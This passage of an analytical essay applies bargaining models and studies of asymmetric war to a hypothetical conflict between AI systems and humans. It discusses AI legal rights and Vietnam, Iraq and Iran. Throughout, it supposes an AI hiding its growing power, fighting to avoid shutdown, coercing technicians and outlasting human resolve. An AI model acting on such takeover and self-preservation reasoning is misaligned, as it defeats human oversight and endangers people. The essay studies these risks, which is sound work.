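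States often have a record of earlier wars with each other and know roughly what weapons the other side has bought. The first war between AI and humans would have no such record, and much of it might take place on computer networks. Benchmarks would not help much, since nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. Engineers can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and its behaviour may change in situations unlike those in its training. These difficulties might only make both sides uncertain, but Goldstein expects them to disagree about who would win. He argues that AIs and humans may reason from evidence in very different ways, and that many people will put humans' chance of winning at close to 1 because they assume an AI can only ever be an obedient tool.

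This part of the argument seems plausible, but a cognitive advantage might also help prevent such a war. An AI that was good at predicting people would know what they believed about its chances, and it might devise a test that proved its strength without revealing how to counter it. Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities and war games involving AI systems, which could bring the two sides' estimates closer together before any crisis.

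War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds, if the odds are about to change. Suppose there is a prize of 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, and the costs of war are as before. War in the first year is worth $2 \times 0.8 - 0.15 = 1.45$ to humans. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize in the first year and 0.3 in the second, when the AI will insist on at least 0.7. That totals 1.3, so they attack in the first year.

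The AI would prefer to avoid this. War in the first year is worth only 0.3 to it, so it would accept a total of 0.4 over the two years, which would leave humans 1.6. But once it is stronger it will want to break that deal, and humans know this. Goldstein's example of such a preventive attack is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

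Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power, because more data and computation make them better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve their own successors. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because when power shifts gradually, the sides may be able to keep adjusting the terms of a deal, as Fearon argued in a later paper.

A bargain can also itself change the balance of power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can demand more. If the AI agrees to an off-switch, it becomes much weaker. This makes it difficult to compromise on either issue.

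Humans who expect an AI to grow more powerful also have a reason to act against it while it is still weak, when its cognitive advantage is least likely to be enough to win. An AI that understood this would try to hide its growth or make itself useful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that, for the same reason, a state might attack a rival that was close to building superintelligence, before the rival could use it.

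Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it started. The payoffs below are from the paper, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but each should do so only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Human enemies often become that confident by relying on what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline can be a focal point, as can the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

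These limits tend to work best when they matter to both sides. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. But an AI that could copy itself elsewhere might care little about losing territory or a cluster.

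The most serious objection is that the model doesn't cover AI systems dramatically stronger than humans. Goldstein excludes them because models of bargaining don't apply when the gap in strength is like that between people and ants. A reader of the LessWrong post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which introduces the paper, objected that finding a way to bargain with people would solve very little of what threatens ants. This doesn't refute the model, but the model can't be used to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who are worried about superintelligence. Its usefulness depends on how long AI systems that can threaten humans remain vulnerable to them.

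The model also treats each side as one decision-maker, which leaves out the problem of keeping a coalition together.

### Legal rights as a way to avoid the fight

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein ask in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) whether the law could make peace more attractive. They too focus on the middle range, which they call "moderate-power" AI and expect to be the usual case in the short and medium term. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would be risky for it too.

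Under current law, AI systems are property. A company can shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and it has good reason to, because a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the AI fights back. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, with the AI's listed first.

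| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores humans | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by the AI is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though both could have had 3,000 if neither attacked.

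Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler legal remedies. Threatening an AI with punishment would add little, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. Humans could instead promise the AI a right not to be shut down, but they could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable, and any benefit to the AI would come from a roughly equal loss to humans. They argue that in many cases no set of such protections would end the dilemma.

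They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But ordinary trade could continue as long as there was peace. For example, humans might offer an AI computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and over time the gains could become enormous, but a war would end them.

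The table shows roughly how large the gains have to be. If trade adds $G$ to each side's payoff from mutual peace, and nothing else changes, a side that expects peace should keep it when $3{,}000 + G > 5{,}000$, so $G$ has to exceed 2,000. Even then, a side that expects an attack should still attack, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Such gains turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game like Goldstein's choice between limited and total war, in which the outcome depends on trust. The larger the gains, the less trust is needed. With $G = 4{,}000$, a side should keep the peace if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above one third. With $G = 11{,}000$, that threshold falls to one tenth.

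The proposal could itself cause the kind of shift in power that Goldstein discusses. An AI that can own property and keep its earnings can buy more computers, hire people and pay for research, all of which would improve its chances in a later war. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to attack before the AI became rich. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not solve every problem, and they discuss further duties that the law could impose on AI systems. But those duties would have to slow the AI's growth in power without removing its reason to trade.

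A legislature could also repeal AIs' contract rights. Salib and Goldstein raise a similar objection to protection from shutdown, which they criticise partly because humans couldn't promise to maintain it. But humans too would lose if repealing contract rights ended profitable trade, so as a group they would have a continuing reason to keep those rights. A particular company might still gain from replacing an AI that was keeping some of its earnings.

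Another objection is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with the theory of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by paying them to do some of the work, if its own time was more valuable elsewhere. This could keep trade going for longer than many people expect. But the theory compares trading with not trading, and the AI could also take what it wanted. Human workers use land, electricity and raw materials that an AI could use itself. If it could easily seize these and use them to run more copies of itself, it might gain more than it would by trading.

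## How strategy mismatch helps the weaker side in war

If bargaining fails and the two sides fight, the one with more people and weapons should usually win. Theorists of international relations have assumed this since Thucydides. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested the assumption on two centuries of *asymmetric wars*, in which one side had far greater material power than the other. His later book with the same title covers 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the weaker side won 28.5 per cent.

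Arreguín-Toft explains these results mainly by strategy, and opens with the 1974 boxing match between Muhammad Ali and George Foreman. Foreman was the hardest hitter of his generation. Ali leaned back on the elastic ropes, which absorbed much of the force of Foreman's punches, and knocked him out in the eighth round, when Foreman was exhausted.

### Direct and indirect approaches

A *direct approach* aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, and an *indirect approach* aims to destroy its will to fight. The theory assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends. Each side can use either approach, which gives four strategies.

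| | Direct approach | Indirect approach |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side | *Direct attack*: destroy the enemy's forces and take its cities and territory | *Barbarism*: systematically break the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians |
| Weak side | *Direct defence*: use armed forces to stop the attack | *Guerrilla warfare*: avoid battle and impose losses and delay |

When a direct attack meets a direct defence, both sides try to win the same battles, and the stronger army usually wins them quickly. Guerrillas refuse those battles. They give up towns and farmland, hide in mountains or among sympathetic villagers, and attack when the odds suit them. The strong side's soldiers have trouble telling guerrillas from civilians, so they kill civilians too, which provokes resistance. Such a war, in which one side uses a direct approach and the other an indirect one, is a *strategy mismatch*.

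The reverse mismatch occurs when the strong side bombs or blockades a country defending itself with regular forces. Such campaigns are slow and often strengthen the will to resist that they are meant to break, as German bombing did in London.

Delay hurts the strong side because its leaders and public expected an easy victory. As the war drags on, they must either escalate, which increases losses and spending, or look incompetent. Pressure to stop grows at home, especially if, as the political scientist Andrew Mack argued, the strong side has less at stake.

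An indirect approach doesn't have to involve guerrillas. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences gives the example of attacks on Red Sea shipping by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. The attackers can make the route unreliable without controlling it, which causes delays and higher insurance costs for shipping companies and forces stronger states to keep patrolling.

Barbarism against guerrillas counts as a match, so under the theory the strong side should win. Guerrillas need a sanctuary and a supportive population, and barbarism attacks both. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the combatants killed on both sides. The surviving Boer commanders had chosen guerrilla warfare partly because they trusted the British to behave decently.

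Guerrilla warfare depends on the enemy's restraint because it leaves the guerrillas' families and farms under enemy control. It may be hopeless against an attacker who wants to kill the population. The theory therefore offers limited reassurance about a hostile AI, which might not need human cooperation or have to answer to a public.

### Which wars count

Most of the data come from the Correlates of War project, which records wars since 1816. For each side, Arreguín-Toft multiplied the population by the size of the armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. With $P$ for population, $F$ for armed forces, and the subscripts $S$ and $W$ for the strong and weak sides, a war qualified if

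$$\frac{P_S F_S / 2}{P_W F_W} \ge 5$$

This is less lopsided than it sounds, because the formula multiplies population by forces. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would qualify.

The formula also leaves out technology, training and leadership. By this measure China was the stronger side in the Second Opium War, which it lost to Britain and France. The data count Japan's defeats of China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel's victory in 1967, as wins for the weaker side. Both sides used the same approach in all four wars, so the winners did not need a mismatch. Some of the 28.5 per cent therefore reflects advantages in skill and equipment, and a side with a large cognitive advantage could be counted as a weaker side that won.

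Stalemates and unfinished wars, such as the Korean War, count as losses for the strong side. This is reasonable if the weak side only needs to survive, but it makes weak sides look more successful than a count of outright victories would.

### How much a mismatch helps

Adrien Schu, in a French Ministry of Defence review of *How the Weak Win Wars*, reproduces the book's main result:

| | Strong side won | Weak side won | Number of wars |
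|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76.8% | 23.2% | 151 |
| Mismatch | 36.4% | 63.6% | 22 |

In the 2001 article, wars in which both sides used the same approach lasted 2.69 years on average, while wars in which their approaches differed lasted 4.86 years. This fits the idea that delay helps the weaker side but doesn't prove it, because a strong side that is winning easily also finishes sooner.

The weak side's 63.6 per cent win rate in mismatched wars comes from a small sample of 22. The 95 per cent interval, calculated here from the counts, is roughly 43 to 80 per cent, so a mismatch might make the weak side a clear favourite or leave it with slightly worse than even odds. The same calculation for same-approach wars gives 17 to 31 per cent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

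Three debatable cases could change the estimate. The 14 mismatches counted as wins for the weak side include East Timor in 1974–75, but Indonesia invaded in 1975 and stayed until 1999. They also include the Arab Revolt, during which the Ottoman Empire was also fighting Britain, and the Philippine revolt of 1896–98, during which Spain went to war with the United States. Counting East Timor as a loss and leaving out the other two would give the weak side 11 wins in 20.

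### Predicting the enemy's approach

Arreguín-Toft writes that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, so a side that can predict its enemy's strategy can greatly improve its chances of winning. The book's results allow a rough estimate of the size of this improvement.

Suppose that the percentages in the table were fixed odds and that each side could freely choose either approach. The strong side would want to match the weak side's approach, and the weak side would want to avoid a match, as in the game of matching pennies. If neither could foresee the other's choice, each should choose at random, and the weak side would win about 43 per cent of the time. If the weak side could see the strong side's choice before making its own, it would win 64 per cent of the time. If the strong side could see the weak side's choice first, the weak side would win only 23 per cent of the time.

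Better prediction would thus raise either side's chance of winning by about 20 percentage points without any extra soldiers. That is a large gain from a cognitive advantage, but even with perfect prediction, the weak side would still lose more than a third of its wars.

Real armies can't choose so freely. If they could, about half of the wars in the table would be mismatches, but only 22 of the 173 were. An army trained and equipped for tank battles can't quickly switch to hunting guerrillas, and many weak countries have no sanctuary to fight from.

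The sides that did achieve a mismatch may therefore have been unusual in ways that also helped them win. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, object that a side's other characteristics may determine its strategy. For example, a movement with loyal villagers and a friendly neighbouring state is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and would probably have done better than most with any strategy.

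Arreguín-Toft did check one such factor, outside support. Among weak sides that received none, those in mismatches were still three times as likely to win as those in same-approach wars. But as Lyall and Wilson point out, the comparison doesn't adjust for terrain, type of government or the exact balance of power. It also combines conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, which may be won for different reasons.

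### Why weak sides began to win more often

Weaker sides have won a growing share of asymmetric wars, and strategy mismatches have become more common. The table combines the book's figures for victories with the 2001 article's figures for mismatches, which end in 1998.

| Period | Wars the weak side won | Wars that were mismatches | Mismatches the weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 2 of 2 |
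| 1850–99 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 3 of 7 |
| 1900–49 | 34.9% | 16.1% | 2 of 5 |
| 1950–99 | 51.2% | 22.2% | 7 of 8 |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to imitation. After the Second World War, the great powers built armies for fast mechanised warfare, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied the guerrilla methods Mao Zedong had used to take power in China. As a result, strong sides using a direct approach more often faced weak sides using an indirect one.

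That can account for only a small part of the change. If weak sides had always won 63.6 per cent of mismatches and 23.2 per cent of other wars, the increase in mismatches would have raised their share of victories by

$$(0.222 - 0.059) \times (0.636 - 0.232) \approx 0.07$$

This calculation, again made here and not by Arreguín-Toft, gives an increase of about 7 percentage points. The actual increase was 39.

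Schu reaches a similar conclusion by looking only at same-approach wars. The weak side won 7 per cent of these in 1800–49 and 32 per cent in 1950–2003, so something other than mismatches was helping it. Schu also asks why, if weak sides learned from one another's successes, strong sides could not learn from one another's failures.

Some of the apparent benefit of a mismatch may also come from the period in which so many of these wars took place. Half of the weak sides' 14 wins in mismatches came after 1950 (see the last column of the table), when weak sides were winning about half of all asymmetric wars. Between 1850 and 1949, they won only 5 of 12 mismatches.

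Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers' win rate fell from 81 per cent before the First World War to 40 per cent after it, and other states' fell from 80 to 33 per cent. The spread of guerrilla warfare can't explain this decline, since every insurgent group in the data used it. Arreguín-Toft could reply that strong sides had become less willing to use barbarism, which would also produce more mismatches.

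Their own explanation is that armies came to rely on machines. Nineteenth-century armies bought or seized much of their food locally, so soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and learned who supported whom. Mechanised armies bring their supplies from far away, live on isolated bases and have fewer infantry, so they learn less about the population and struggle more to tell insurgents from civilians. In wars since 1918, the most mechanised quarter of armies had about a 50 per cent lower estimated probability of winning than the least mechanised quarter, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 89 per cent.

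If this is right, the strong side's equipment made it better at fighting battles but gave it less of the information it needed. An AI that could track people through phones and cameras might not face the same trade-off. Guerrillas would then lose much of the protection they had against armies that could not recognise them.

Other researchers emphasize politics more. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that nineteenth-century colonial powers had strong political will, local collaborators and little foreign opposition, while their successors faced apathetic publics and hostile superpowers. Lyall and Wilson also found that states did much worse when they were foreign occupiers or when insurgents had outside help, but that mountainous terrain made no clear difference.

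Irajpanah (2025), in *The Balance of Restraint*, agrees with Arreguín-Toft that time matters. In a new dataset of wars since 1800, wars between unequal sides became much longer after 1918, while wars between equal sides did not. But wars lasted longer when neither side showed restraint, which is hard to reconcile with Arreguín-Toft's view that barbarism against guerrillas ends wars quickly.

### Choosing which wars to fight

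Weak sides often give in without fighting when they expect to lose, and a dataset of wars leaves out these defeats. Suppose a strong country makes demands of 100 weak ones. Seventy would have a 5 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give in. The other 30 have a 30 per cent chance and fight. These 30 win 9 of their wars, close to the proportion in the book. If all 100 had fought, they would have won only 12 or 13.

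Strong sides also choose which wars to fight. MacDonald lists "flexibility to pick their battles" among the advantages of nineteenth-century colonial powers. If they avoided the hardest opponents, their high success rate exaggerates how well they would have done against all opponents. The data would also omit a weak country that was never attacked because stronger countries expected heavy losses, even though it got what it wanted. The two kinds of selection bias the figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

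*Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) compares types of civil war between 1944 and 2004. Wars between a regular army and lightly armed guerrillas lasted 113 months on average, compared with 40 months when both sides had heavy weapons. Yet governments won 66 per cent of the guerrilla wars and rebels only 11 per cent, with most of the rest ending in draws. Counting draws as losses for the strong side, as Arreguín-Toft does, would triple the rebels' success rate.

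Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that guerrilla warfare makes a rebellion easier to start and sustain, but not easier to win. Groups that would otherwise have had no chance can fight, but most of them still lose. Rebels did best in conventional civil wars, where they also tended to have much larger forces. This doesn't mean, therefore, that a small group should abandon guerrilla warfare for open battle.

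A war between AI and humans would also happen only if somebody chose it. As in Fearon's model of bargaining, the weaker side would have a reason to settle or wait unless it saw some chance of winning. The odds of winning such a war therefore can't be estimated from the overall record of asymmetric wars, particularly if the AI could choose when to start it.

### Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft uses the American war in Vietnam to show how mismatches work. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. By the formula above, the United States was about 49 times as strong. He divides the American effort into four contests, which largely overlapped.

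| Contest | American approach | Communist approach | Who won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | The guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and killings of guerrilla leaders | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

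The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, was supposed to hurt North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South. North Vietnam defended itself with fighter aircraft and missiles. The raids strengthened nationalist feeling, and the government never considered changing its war aims.

On the ground, American troops regularly destroyed North Vietnamese units in open battle. North Vietnam studied these defeats, then had its soldiers fight so close to American troops that the Americans couldn't safely use aircraft or artillery. It also moved more resources into the guerrilla campaign. It had one army ready for regular battles and another for guerrilla warfare, so it could switch approaches faster than the United States.

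American units first looked for the guerrillas with methods designed for a war in Europe. Their heavy use of artillery and air strikes killed many civilians and turned potential allies against them. The US Marines did better in some areas by placing small units in villages alongside local fighters. Lyall and Wilson mention that observers rated villages under the Marines' protection as more politically reliable than similar ones under mechanised army units. But this method was slow, and delay favoured the guerrillas.

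The United States then turned to harsher methods. It moved villagers into fortified settlements, but corruption helped to ruin that programme. It also killed many guerrilla leaders through the Phoenix programme, which Arreguín-Toft considers a military success. He says that the United States had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. But the war went on, American opinion turned against it, and the troops left in 1973.

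This account makes sense of the war, but it also shows how much the theory depends on how campaigns are classified. Under the article's rules, a bombing campaign that harms civilians counts as barbarism, a form of indirect attack, if it continues after evidence casts serious doubt on whether it works. A similar campaign that was clearly working might count as a direct attack. The rule makes indirect attacks look less effective than they may be, because a campaign's failure helps determine whether it counts as indirect.

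Vietnam's place in the statistics is also unclear. A note in the 2001 article describes the war as a mismatch, but the article's list of cases codes it as a same-approach war. Moving it would hardly change the result, giving weak sides 15 wins in 23 mismatches instead of 14 in 22. More surprisingly, the list also codes France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, as same-approach wars, so three of the best-known guerrilla victories of the twentieth century count as exceptions to the theory.

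Arreguín-Toft explains cases like Algeria by arguing that barbarism can win the fighting but prevent a lasting political victory. French forces used torture to defeat the insurgents in the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the torture became public, it increased opposition in France and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country in 1962. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a side can win militarily and still lose the war.

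Judging a war too early can hide the stronger side's eventual defeat. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book says his theory explains how the United States won in Afghanistan in a few months in 2002. But the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

Schu makes the same criticism of the Vietnam case. If the communists had lost the military contest by 1969, the war was decided by how long each side was willing to continue, not by whether their strategies matched. Arreguín-Toft accepts that American public opinion forced the withdrawal, but argues that it could do so only because victory was taking much longer than expected. After its losses in 1968, North Vietnam cut back its attacks, withdrew some of its troops from the South and waited for the Americans to leave.

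## How war aims and tolerance for losses decide who gives up

North Vietnam could wait because it was willing to accept far greater losses than the United States was. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that this difference comes from the gap in power itself. Nationalists in Vietnam, Algeria and Indonesia could not invade the countries they were fighting, so they could not threaten those countries' survival. The strong states, however, occupied the nationalists' homelands. The weak side was therefore fighting a total war and the strong side a limited one. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 per cent of the American population.

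The weak side could win only by making it politically impossible for the strong state to continue, because the strong state could send more troops even if those in the field were destroyed. To do that, the weak side had to survive and keep inflicting losses. Mack distinguishes direct costs, such as dead soldiers and lost equipment, from the indirect costs that follow, such as higher taxes, conscription and quarrels over whether the war is worth it. Only the indirect costs force a withdrawal. People dispute whether weapons should come before welfare in a limited war, but not in a total one. Sending more troops makes these disputes worse, while bringing some home leaves territory unguarded.

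A battle can therefore affect politics at home much more than it affects the military balance. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of France's forces in Indochina, but it left the French government unable to continue the war. In 1968 the American army could describe the communists' Tet offensive as a communist defeat, judging by the number of dead. Yet President Johnson decided not to run again, and the army did not get the 200,000 extra men it asked for. Mack cites Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary that guerrillas win if they avoid losing.

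Censorship may not stop a country from giving up a war. Portugal was a dictatorship when it fought independence movements in Africa, and its people could not protest as Americans did. But its elite disagreed about whether the wars were worth fighting, and after a coup in 1974 the new leaders admitted they could not win. The Soviet Union did crush resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it did so quickly, and its leaders believed their own security was at stake.

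Arreguín-Toft has three objections to Mack's argument. First, powerful states often act as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa because it thought it had to win to keep control of the Cape, and so of the sea route to India. Second, Mack's argument depends on wars lasting a long time, but it doesn't explain why some do and others end quickly. Third, if a large gap in power makes the strong side less determined, weak sides should have won about equally often in every period, but they have won more and more often.

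The last objection is less damaging than it looks. Mack says colonial armies won quickly because their opponents met them in open battle, so the public at home had no time to tire of the war. But this explanation relies on the weak side's strategy, as Arreguín-Toft's theory does. The two accounts fit together fairly well if strategy affects how long a war lasts and the stakes affect how long the strong side will put up with it.

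### Why strong states start wars they later abandon

A strong state should not start a war it cares too little about to finish. In *At What Price Victory?*, the political scientist Sullivan (2008) explains that states start such wars because they are uncertain what losses victory will require. Her model can be described with three quantities: the state's *cost tolerance* $T$, which is the losses it will bear before it gives up its aim; the losses $\hat{C}$ it expects victory to require; and the losses $C$ victory would actually require.

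1. The state goes to war if $\hat{C} < T$.
2. As it fights, its losses mount and it learns more about $C$.
3. If it achieves its aim before its losses reach $T$, it wins.
4. If its losses reach $T$ first, it withdraws, even if its army is undefeated.

A failed war is therefore one in which

$$\hat{C} < T < C$$

Suppose a state will bear losses of up to 100 and expects to lose 60 in winning. If the true losses are equally likely to be 30 higher or 30 lower, they are either 90 or 30, and the state wins in either case. If they are equally likely to be 50 higher or 50 lower, they are either 110 or 10, and the state fails half the time. Its army and its average estimate are the same in both examples, so the failures come only from the extra uncertainty.

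Sullivan adds that when losses are harder to predict, a state has to fight longer before it can estimate them accurately. Its failed wars therefore tend to be long and to involve heavy losses.

In practice $T$ can change during a war. *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile of her research, describes a study that found worry about the costs of withdrawing could influence the public more than worry about the costs of fighting. Once an intervention had begun, people were more willing to continue it if it involved more than 10,000 ground troops. Another study found that as a leader's approval fell, left-leaning governments tended to bring troops home while right-leaning ones tended to fight on. In January 2007, with support for the Iraq war falling, President George W. Bush announced that he was sending 21,500 more troops. This supports Arreguín-Toft's point that a state's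 determination can grow after it enters a war.

### Aims that need the opponent's cooperation

The size of the error depends on the state's aim. Force alone can achieve some aims, such as driving an army out of a territory. A *compliance aim* succeeds only if the opponent changes its behaviour, for example by ending its support for a rebellion.

With the first kind of aim, the cost depends mostly on the two sides' forces, which spies and satellites can count. With a compliance aim, it also depends on how much the opponent will endure before giving in. Let $T_W$ be the weak side's cost tolerance, and suppose the strong side loses $r$ soldiers for every soldier the weak side loses. Forcing the weak side to comply then costs the strong side

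$$C = r\,T_W$$

A strong side might kill ten enemy soldiers for each one it loses, so $r = 0.1$, and be willing to accept 50,000 deaths. If the enemy would give in after 400,000 deaths, the strong side wins after losing 40,000 soldiers. If an enemy with the same weapons would hold out until it had lost a million, the strong side would have to lose 100,000 to win, so it gives up despite winning every battle.

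The United States faced this problem in Vietnam. Its planners assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the southern guerrillas after a certain level of losses, but they did not know what that level was. Arreguín-Toft notes that the search for this breaking point bitterly divided the Johnson administration. By 1967 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that reaching it would mean virtual genocide.

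An opponent can't easily prove its cost tolerance, either, because it has a reason to exaggerate, as in Fearon's model.

### Major powers' record since 1945

Sullivan studied 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major power failed to achieve its main aim in 39 per cent of them, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*, a press release about her research. The most important influence on the result was whether force alone could achieve the aim. The 2008 paper gives these figures:

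| Major power's aim | Average length | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Force alone could achieve it | 15 months | 75% |
| It needed the opponent's compliance | 36 months | fewer than 50% |

Her earlier study, from 2007, found a still worse record for compliance aims, with the weak side frustrating almost two thirds of them.

Sullivan also built a statistical model that estimates a major power's chance of success from its aim, the type of opponent, and whether either side has allies. The model estimated a 7 per cent chance of success for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s and a 93 per cent chance for the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Both wars had ended long before the study appeared, so these estimates were not forecasts. The model classified 80 per cent of the conflicts correctly, while always predicting success for the major power would have been right 61 per cent of the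 time.

Sullivan doesn't think poor strategy or weak resolve can explain the overall pattern. Strong states can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and switch to another more easily than their opponents can. Before the Gulf War, many analysts predicted a hard fight because the Iraqi army was highly determined, but the coalition won quickly. Under Sullivan's theory, Iraqi determination mattered less because the coalition's aim was to push that army out of Kuwait.

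In the Iraq war that began in 2003, one kind of aim turned into the other. In the model, the United States had almost a 70 per cent chance of success when the aim was to remove Saddam Hussein's government. The aim then became keeping a new government in power. Without the population's support for that government, the chance of success fell to just under 26 per cent, with an estimated duration of ten years. Sullivan argued that killing insurgents would not be enough, because others would replace them for as long as the population supported the insurgency.

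The figures don't prove that compliance aims cause failure. A government may choose such an aim because it expects conquest to bring too many losses, in which case the war would have been hard to win with any aim. Many wars also have several aims, so a researcher has to decide which was the main one.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026 is an example. Sachs (2026), in *To Win a War, Know What You’re Fighting For*, identifies three goals: regime change, reducing Iran's capacity to threaten its neighbours, and gaining leverage for a nuclear deal. Bombing can destroy missiles, but a deal needs Iran's agreement. In July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) reported that Iran's government had neither collapsed nor given in. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, from a Brazilian think tank, similarly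 argues that the United States raised its own costs without getting Iran to comply.

Schmitt (2026) writes in *The Iran War* that by November the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* takes a more favourable view, but it recommends giving up on final victory and keeping Iran weaker than it was in 2023. Continued force might achieve that without an agreement. But the case doesn't fit Sullivan's division perfectly, because Chatham House found that the campaign had not fundamentally degraded Iran's strategic capabilities, which force alone was supposed to do.

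### What an AI would want from people

An AI that needed people to work for it, accept its rule or obey its orders would have a compliance aim. It might win every clash and still not get what it wanted, because people can strike, sabotage equipment or work badly on purpose. A cognitive advantage might help it judge people's tolerance for losses better than American planners judged North Vietnam's, and so avoid fights it could not finish. It might also find ways to impose losses while taking fewer itself, which would lower $r$. And it might not need to break a whole population's will if it could pay or threaten a few thousand technicians.

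An AI that only needed people out of the way would not have this difficulty, because it would not need anyone to give in. People's willingness to suffer would therefore protect them much less. The closest cases in Sullivan's research are attempts to seize territory or overthrow a government with ground forces, in which militarily strong states almost always succeeded. Disabling all of humanity would be a far larger task than either, but an AI that did not value human lives would have no reason to stop where McNamara did.

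People would probably fiercely resist an AI that threatened everyone, because they would all have the same reason to fight as communists in Nazi-occupied Europe. Mack observes that communists often led the resistance there because surrender meant extermination for them, while most other people at first preferred to surrender.

The AI might tolerate very heavy losses, since it may have no voters, conscripts or grieving families. Portugal's experience suggests that silencing the public does not remove every political limit, because the people in charge can still disagree about what losses to accept. Several AI systems with different goals might split in the same way, though identical copies with the same goals probably would not.

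Much would depend on whether the AI could safely stop fighting. The strong states in these wars seldom lost on the battlefield, and their own survival was not at stake. France could leave Algeria and the United States could leave Vietnam, and both remained major powers. The weak sides' success in these wars is therefore poor evidence that they could have outlasted an opponent that was unable to withdraw. Mack expected white settlers in Rhodesia to be in many ways more formidable than a far stronger colonial power, because they were fighting for their own survival and would accept almost no limits on force. An AI that expected humans to shut it down if it stopped fighting would be in a similar position. White rule in Rhodesia nevertheless ended in 1980, so fighting for survival does not guarantee victory.

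Humans might instead be the ones to give up. At the start they would have far more resources than the AI, and if it did not seem to threaten their survival, they would be fighting a limited war. Switching off the data centres it was using could cut off services that businesses and hospitals relied on, and voters might decide that the danger did not justify the disruption. Any one government would also need other countries to shut down the copies on their territory, which is a compliance aim. Like Mack's insurgents, the AI could then win by surviving until humans gave up, as long as it never looked dangerous enough for them to treat the war as total.

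## Conquests by small forces and contests between species

Studies of war are hard to apply to AI because they measure material power. Arreguín-Toft and Sullivan counted soldiers, populations and allies in wars where humans commanded both sides. In terms of $p(c, m, G)$, these wars differ enormously in $m$ and $G$, but $c$ stays within the range of human ability. The data therefore cannot show how $p$ would change if $c$ were far above that range.

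It is also unclear whether an AI would be the stronger or the weaker side. Past victories by weaker armies are encouraging for humanity only if the AI is the stronger side. As the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a new AI would probably start out in a laboratory with very little money. If it fought at that stage, it would be the materially weaker side, and the 28.5 per cent of asymmetric wars won by weak sides would count in its favour.

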